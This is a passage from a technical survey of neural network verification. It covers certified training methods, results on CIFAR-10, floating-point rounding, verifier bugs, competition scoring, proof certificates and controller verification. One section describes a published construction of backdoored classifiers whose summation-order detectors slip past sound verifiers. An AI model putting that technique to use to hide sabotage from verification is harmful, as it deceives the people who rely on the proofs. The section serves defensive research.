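SABR computes interval bounds over a small box inside the permitted region, placed around the worst input that a PGD attack finds. On the small network, if the attack finds x = 0.5, a box a tenth as wide as the full region runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the interval bound on f is 0.6. SABR then correctly assigns no penalty to the true property "f ≤ 0.6". But if the attack gets stuck at x = −0.5, the bound is 0, and SABR also assigns no penalty to the false property "f ≤ 0.4". For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals by a constant factor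 at every ReLU, which makes the bound invalid even for the small box.

TAPS splits the network by depth. It uses intervals for the earlier layers, then runs a PGD attack on the later layers within the box of values that the intervals allow. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel out. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

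(1 − w)·attack loss + w·interval loss

Suppose w is 0.1 and the attack on the small network is stuck at x = −0.5. For "f ≤ 0.4", the attack penalty is 0 and the interval penalty is 0.6, so the mixed penalty is 0.06. The true worst penalty is 0.1, so the mixed penalty is not an upper bound on it.

A very low MTL-IBP loss would still be a proof, because neither part can be negative, so the interval loss is at most the total divided by w. With w = 0.01, the total would have to be below 0.0069 to guarantee that an image is certified. A low SABR or TAPS loss would not be a proof, because neither method computes a bound that covers the whole region and the whole network.

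With these methods, the proofs have to come from a verifier that runs after training, and the choice of verifier affects the result a great deal. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 and ε = 2/255, then checked them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound:

| Training | Correct on unmodified images | Proved by CROWN alone | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
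| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. A complete verifier could add at most about 4 percentage points to the proven share for IBP. For SABR and MTL-IBP, it could add up to about 18, and it does add most of these. For the original MTL-IBP network, incomplete verification proved 51.35% of images robust, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. IBP would appear to be the better method if CROWN were the only verifier used. At ε = 8/255, however, branch and bound raised the share for MTL-IBP only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

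The weight w controls how much of this is possible. Melis and colleagues varied w in their own mixed loss on TinyImageNet. As they lowered w from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy on unmodified and attacked images rose. The share of proved images also rose at first, but then collapsed. A developer who looked only at the attack results would have missed the collapse and kept lowering w.

### Accuracy and proofs on CIFAR-10

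Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a stated verifier proves robust at a stated ε. The table compares training methods on the same seven-layer convolutional network. Each cell gives accuracy on unmodified images, accuracy on attacked images and certified accuracy, in that order, as percentages. PGD and EDAC are adversarial training methods, and EDAC is the more recent. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, adds an interval loss to training on the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. They verified their networks with α,β-CROWN. All other rows come from Mao and colleagues, who used MN-BaB.

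| Training | ε = 2/255: clean / attacked / certified | ε = 8/255: clean / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / 72.41 / about 0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 / 72.42 / about 0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 |
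| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |

For ε = 2/255, combining IBP with an attack during training improves on IBP alone in every column. MTL-IBP gains more than 11 percentage points in accuracy on unmodified images and more than 8 in certified accuracy, but leaves 3.28% of images undecided, compared with 0.11% for IBP. For ε = 8/255, the ReLU networks trained with IBP, SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT are within 0.6 points of each other in certified accuracy.

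Some of the differences between methods come from tuning. After an automated search by Kaulen and colleagues, one SABR network reached 81.96% accuracy on unmodified images and 64.11% certified accuracy for ε = 2/255. For ε = 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy, so certified accuracy has hardly changed at this ε since the method's early years. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, 28.19%, but they compared it with Mao and colleagues' figures for the older methods. With the settings from the automated search, MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% at almost the same accuracy on unmodified images.

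All of these figures are probably too high as estimates for new images. Researchers commonly choose the training settings that give the best results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they chose the settings on separate validation images instead, the results for ε = 2/255 were worse for every method. The proofs for individual test images remain valid.

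Verifying networks trained with the mixed methods also takes a lot of computing. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN took 1,311 hours for the selected MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that take little computing to verify, instead of extending time limits to verify a few more images.

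One method, SortNet, comes close to making a separate verifier unnecessary. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz whatever the weights are, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε. A lead of more than 2ε for the correct label therefore proves that no such change can alter the prediction, and checking the lead takes only one run of the network. For ε = 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, higher than any ReLU network in the table. For ε = 2/255, it reaches only 56.94%, well behind the mixed methods.

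### Robust against attacks but unprovable

The adversarially trained networks in the table resist attacks better than most of the certified ones, yet their certified accuracy is about zero. That figure comes from only the first ten images. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds for each and could not prove robustness for any of them. If those ten are typical, the share of all images that could be proved robust this way could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

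De Palma checked 500 images per data set, with a different verifier and up to 600 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network resisted AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 73.26% of the full test set, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images. With ε = 8/255 it proved robustness for none, and on TinyImageNet with ε = 1/255 it did so for 17.4%. A verifier can therefore sometimes prove robustness for adversarially trained networks, especially when ε is very small.

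For the CIFAR-10 network, the true robustness could be almost anywhere between 1.2% and 73.26%, because the attacks may have missed counterexamples and the verifier's bounds may be too loose. On the small MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues studied, an exact solver proved robustness for nearly all the images that had survived the attack at ε = 0.03. Attack results may be similarly accurate for larger networks, but nobody can currently check.

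The two versions of the small network, f and g, show how a network can be robust but hard to prove robust. Their outputs are equal everywhere on the region from −1 to 1, so an attack on the outputs finds the same worst value for both. Adversarial training therefore does not favor either one, but interval arithmetic proves that the output is at most 0.6 for g and fails to prove it for f.

In a large network, much of the difference comes from unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by adding 50 random perturbations to MNIST images and counting the ReLUs that switched on or off. Adversarial and certified training both left fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, but for ε = 0.1 the EDAC network had about three times as many as the IBP network.

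ReLU-stability regularisation reduces this number directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as an addition to adversarial training. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, the extra loss for that ReLU is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for one that is always active or always inactive, so lowering this loss pushes neurons towards stability. In the small network, relu(x) has l = −1 and u = 1, which gives a loss of 0. For relu(x − 0.5), l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, which gives a loss of −0.24. Moving this second neuron's switching point from 0.5 to 1.1 would make it always inactive and lower its loss to −0.84.

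That change would also make the network violate "f ≤ 0.6", because without the second ReLU, f(x) = relu(x), which rises to 1. The stability loss makes a network easier to analyse whether the property is true or false, so training still needs another term that favours the property, and a verifier still has to check it. Too much stability also limits what the network can compute. If every ReLU were stable over the region, the output would be a straight line there.

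IBP-R, a later method by De Palma and others, adds a related penalty to adversarial training, based on the area of the relaxations that a verifier would use. For a single unstable ReLU, the relaxation is a triangle with area −l·u/2, so the penalty depends on the same product. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, IBP-R networks averaged 79.55% accuracy on unmodified images and 67.53% under attack, and the verifier proved 60.84%. The proved percentage is much higher than the 1.2% above, while accuracy under attack is about 6 points lower.

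Even between two methods designed for certification, the network that does better under attack can have fewer images verified. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, De Palma's method for learning from an adversarially trained teacher, using the same teacher and verifier for both. For ε = 2/255, CC-Dist had higher accuracy on unmodified images (81.04% against 79.21%) and under attack (69.97% against 68.38%), but α,β-CROWN verified 59.80% of images for CC-Dist and 65.20% for AD-CERT. Part of that gap may come from the settings, since CC-Dist reached about 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments.

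## Can a "verified" verdict be wrong, or prove too little?

The certified accuracies in the previous section rely on α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB returning "holds" only for true properties. Bugs and rounding errors can make them return it for false ones. Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. A proof that accounts for rounding may still cover the wrong inputs or leave out the system around the network.

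### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but not the next one. In this format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format, the same calculation gives 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

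Every unit in a network computes a sum, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from run to run.

Rounding can make a program violate a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1) and always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The output falls because the computer rounds the larger input's denominator up. That denominator is just above 16, where floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the function never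 decreases, but the running program would still violate the property.

Two attacks from 2021 exploited numerical errors in verification. Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggered such errors in the mixed-integer solvers that some verifiers use. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. Neither attack works against a verifier that rounds its own bounds safely and uses the same precision as the deployed network.

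### Networks built to fool verifiers

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that even these precautions are not enough. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. Careful interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so it always encloses the exact result. Szász and colleagues proved that it also encloses the floating-point result if it adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed network, but it may not if the order differs.

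They used this to build networks with a backdoor. A small "detector" unit adds up fixed numbers, and its result reveals how the computer is doing the arithmetic. Their hardest detector computes, in 64-bit arithmetic,

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

with 512 ones. In this order, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which activates the backdoor. A verifier that adds in the written order never has to round, so its interval contains only 512. Its interval would include 0 only if it happened to add 2⁵³ first or second.

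Szász and colleagues put several such backdoors into an MNIST classifier that had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. They ran the networks containing order detectors in eight set-ups, covering two software libraries, CPUs and GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and four of ERAN's analyses, on the first 100 test images.

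| Backdoor | Where it became active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the chosen precision, 32-bit or 64-bit | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 set-ups | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 set-ups | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 set-ups | 10 of 10 |

The easy backdoor shows that the same network can behave very differently depending on how it is run. With PyTorch on a GPU, the classifier worked normally on batches of ten images but failed almost completely when it processed the same images one at a time.

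All four configurations that caught the harder backdoor were from ERAN. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since those analyses may use wider intervals or add numbers in a different order.

These results come from networks that someone sabotaged on purpose, with weights that no normal training run would produce, so they don't show that proofs for ordinary networks are usually false. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any tested set-up. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's outputs only slightly, so a property that holds with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. The risk is much greater for a network from an untrusted source, because its supplier may know how the buyer will run it.

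Running the verifier with higher precision doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. Having the verifier sort the numbers and add the largest first doesn't work either, because this doesn't always produce the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard. A more practical solution is to deploy the network in an environment with a fixed order of addition, precision and rounding rule, and have the verifier follow all three. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error.

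### Verifying the program code

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using general-purpose software verifiers that can analyse C code, including its floating-point operations. To test how well these verifiers work on networks, Manino and colleagues created NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems that range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew every answer in advance, either because they had designed the problem to have that answer or because they had checked it by brute force. Brute force is feasible for a function with one 32-bit input, which has only about four billion possible values.

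Eight software verifiers were tested with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, a tool answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one verdict in five was wrong. It gave no verdict on the other 86%. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them the source code of functions such as tanh barely helped. For all but the smallest networks, developers therefore currently have to choose between a proof about an idealised network and no proof at all.

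### Problems with hidden counterexamples

Verifiers, like other programs, also have bugs. To expose them, the α,β-CROWN team planted a counterexample to each of the 50 false properties in SoundnessBench. Standard attacks such as PGD struggle to find these counterexamples. According to the team, a verifier that reports that any of these properties holds probably has a bug.

In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT returned "holds" for 12 of the 50 problems, and CORA did so for 18. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, although a perfect score from another team's tool would be stronger evidence. All three tools had answered every SAT ReLU problem correctly, so a tool can pass one soundness test and fail another, and passing doesn't prove that it has no bugs.

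The official scoring nevertheless gave NeuralSAT and CORA full points for these "holds" verdicts. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers replayed each counterexample on their own machine, where some no longer broke the property because of rounding differences. They therefore published a second set of scores, in which a counterexample counts if it comes within a tolerance of 0.000001. On SoundnessBench, this lowered NeuralSAT's score from 420 to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

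| Tool | Penalties with zero tolerance | Penalties with a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Zero tolerance is clearly too lenient towards false proofs. α,β-CROWN received full points for its 50 counterexamples in both versions, so opposite answers to the same problems earned points under the official scoring. The same happened on the safeNLP text classifiers, where SobolBox officially received credit for 795 proofs although α,β-CROWN had disproved all but 433 of the properties.

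A tolerance can cause the opposite mistake. On the small network f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), the property "f ≤ 0.5" is true, but x = 0.5 would count as a counterexample under the tolerance, so a verifier that correctly returned "holds" would lose 150 points. PyRAT's two penalties, both for camera-movement problems, might be mistakes of this kind. The organisers plan to consider using the right answer directly where it is known in advance. For other problems, they suggest research into counterexamples that work on all hardware.

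### NNV and probabilistic guarantees

Among the image classifiers, the tools disagreed most on CIFAR-100. NNV returned "holds" for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved only 100 and found counterexamples to 29. NNV left ten problems undecided, so at least 19 of its "holds" verdicts must contradict those counterexamples. The scoring with a tolerance penalised exactly 19, so NNV returned "holds" for every problem without a known counterexample and for about two thirds of those with one. Its score for this set fell from 1,900 points, the highest of any tool, to −1,140.

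NNV's probabilistic mode, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction, could produce such a pattern, and so could a bug in one of the other modes. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which mode produced the CIFAR-100 answers. On the similar TinyImageNet classifier, NNV proved nothing.

The simplest form of conformal prediction ranks random samples. Suppose we draw 999 random images from the permitted region and record how far the correct label leads for each. A thousandth random image is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that its lead is smaller than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If the smallest recorded lead is above zero, we can predict with 99.9% probability that the next random image will get the correct label.

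This result comes from random sampling, so it isn't a proof. The difference is easy to overlook because the competition format uses the same "holds" verdict for both kinds of guarantee.

### Proofs that another program can check

Proof certificates are meant to make a "holds" verdict as easy to check as a "violated" one. Omri Isac and colleagues introduced them for Marabou in 2022, and in 2025 Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer published a method for generating and checking them.

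A certificate records how the verifier divided the problem into cases and why each case is impossible. On the small network, the query for "f ≤ 0.6" looks for an input with f > 0.6. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that f = y₁ − 2y₂. A certificate could contain two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0. Since y₂ ≥ 0, f is at most 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then y₁ = x. Adding y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so f is at most 0.5.

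Both cases contradict f > 0.6. For the second case, the certificate only has to list the two inequalities and a weight of 1 for each. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region, that each inequality follows from the network or the case, and that the weighted sum is a contradiction. It doesn't search, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. No valid certificate exists for a false property, so a correct checker would have rejected any certificate for the wrong verdicts on SoundnessBench.

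Producing the weights often takes little extra work, because the verifier needs similar numbers for its own bounds. In β-CROWN, the slopes and multipliers of each case could serve as the weights. Storing and checking them is harder. The proof for the quadrotor controller in an earlier section needed 1.1 billion cases. Even with only 100 four-byte weights per case, its certificate would take 440 GB, and the checker would have to go through all of it. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

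A certificate still applies to the real-number network in the ONNX file, so Szász and colleagues' backdoored classifiers could have valid certificates and still fail once deployed. Checking the certificate also doesn't show whether the developer specified the right property.

### Regions that miss the changes that matter

Local robustness is the clearest example of a property that may prove little even when it is true. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that developers use small regions around known inputs as a substitute for the inputs a network will receive in use.

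For an MNIST image and ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this region includes patterns of faint noise that no scanner would produce. But if the same digit moves one pixel to the side, some pixels at the edge of the stroke change from black to almost white, a difference close to 1. The proof doesn't cover the shifted digit, which lies far outside the region, or the same digit in someone else's handwriting.

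Increasing ε until the region includes the shifted digit doesn't help. With ε close to 1, the region would contain nearly every possible image, including all the other digits, and the property would be false for any useful classifier. Describing the expected change directly makes more sense. The MetaRoom problems do this for camera movements, and another competition set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of a digit. The verifier then analyses the generator and the classifier together. This covers more relevant changes, but only those the generator can produce.

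### The embedding gap

A network receives a list of numbers, while the people who use it care about aircraft, sentences or temperatures. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the complete system as

u(f(e(x)))

where e turns a real-world object x into numbers, f is the network, and u turns the network's output into a decision. The verifier normally sees only f. The difference between what it proves about f and what people want to know about the whole system is called the embedding gap.

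A conversion error can make a correct proof useless. Suppose the small network controls a heater, and its output must stay above −0.05 between 0 and 40 °C. The person who writes the property assumes that the program converts the temperature T to the input x = (T − 20)/20, so the range becomes −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier correctly proves the property for that range. But the program computes x = (T − 20)/10, so at 35 °C the network receives x = 1.5 and outputs −0.5.

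The Vehicle language addresses this gap. Developers state the property in a short, readable form, and a compiler translates it into queries for a verifier. The compiler also catches some errors in advance, such as a list of inputs with the wrong length. Vehicle can then pass the proved property to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, where developers can use it to prove properties of the larger system. CAISAR, a related platform, works with many more verifiers and can combine several of them.

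Both languages depend on a usable description of e. For unit conversions, a one-line formula is enough. For the safeNLP classifiers, e is an entire language model, and for a robot it includes the camera and the lighting. Vehicle can make assumptions about e explicit, but it can't show that they are true.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes the state of the system, which becomes the controller's next input. We can therefore infer little from a property of a single output about where the system will end up. Suppose a position x starts at 0.3 and must never exceed 0.9. If each step adds the small network's output, x moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 1, which breaks the rule. If each step subtracts the output instead, x moves to 0 and stays there. The network satisfies "f ≤ 0.6" in both systems. It also violates "f ≤ 0.4" at x = 0.5 in both, but this is harmless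 in the second system, which never reaches that point.

Verifying the loop between a controller and a physical system requires a model of that system. A tool bounds the controller's outputs over a set of possible states, computes which states the system can reach before the next decision, and repeats this for every step. An overestimate at one step makes the next set too large, so errors can build up quickly.

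*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 such problems. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and some problems remain unsolved. A spacecraft docking manoeuvre looked safe in simulations, but neither of the two tools with published results could prove that it was safe.

One problem, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that gives climb and descent advisories. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The result depends on how fast the aircraft is descending and how strongly the pilot responds:

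| Initial descent | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | Holds | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

The networks are the same in every row, and in the last two rows no advisory could have prevented the violation. The strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up this hard, it is still only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

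The "holds" verdicts also prove less than the original requirement, which covers every possible response. A pilot with up to three accelerations to choose from each second could respond in as many as 59,049 ways over ten seconds, and each column covers only one strategy. The problem description may also contain an embedding error. It gives the climb advisories as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably should be feet per minute. If the model contained the same mistake, the simulated pilot could never reach the required speed and would keep accelerating.

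Assumptions about timing can also reverse a verdict. In the pendulum problem, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools proved the property for this system. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and it found a violation. The verdicts are consistent because they concern different systems.

The training method affects verification here as well. Sasaki and colleagues include a navigation problem with two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with set-based training. CORA proved the property for the first in 412 seconds and for the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for the second.

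### What to report with a result

Even experts can report similar results differently. CORA proved the CartPole problem, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. The results table still lists the problem as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor problem only for a smaller set of starting states, but its table lists the original problem as unknown, which is less likely to mislead. For one of immrax's results, the table and the text contradict each other on whether the property holds.

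A useful report of a verification result should therefore include:

- the exact network file, and whether anyone has changed the weights or converted the file since verification
- the full property in real-world units, and the formula that converts them into the network's inputs
- how the inputs or starting states were chosen, and which ones were removed beforehand
- the verifier's version, settings and mode, including whether the guarantee is probabilistic
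- the hardware and time limit, and separate counts for "holds", "violated" and undecided problems
- the numerical precision of the verifier and of the deployed network, and the library, hardware and batch size used in deployment
- how counterexamples were checked and with what tolerance, and whether another program checked the proofs
- for a controller, the model of the physical system, the time between decisions and any assumptions about human responses

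For example, "α,β-CROWN verified 50% of the CIFAR-100 problems" is true of the 2025 competition but leaves out important details. A better summary is that α,β-CROWN proved 100 of 200 local robustness properties, disproved 29 and left 71 undecided, with 100 seconds per property on a machine with a 24 GB GPU. The reader also needs to know that the team had already removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, and that nobody checked the 100 proofs with a separate program.
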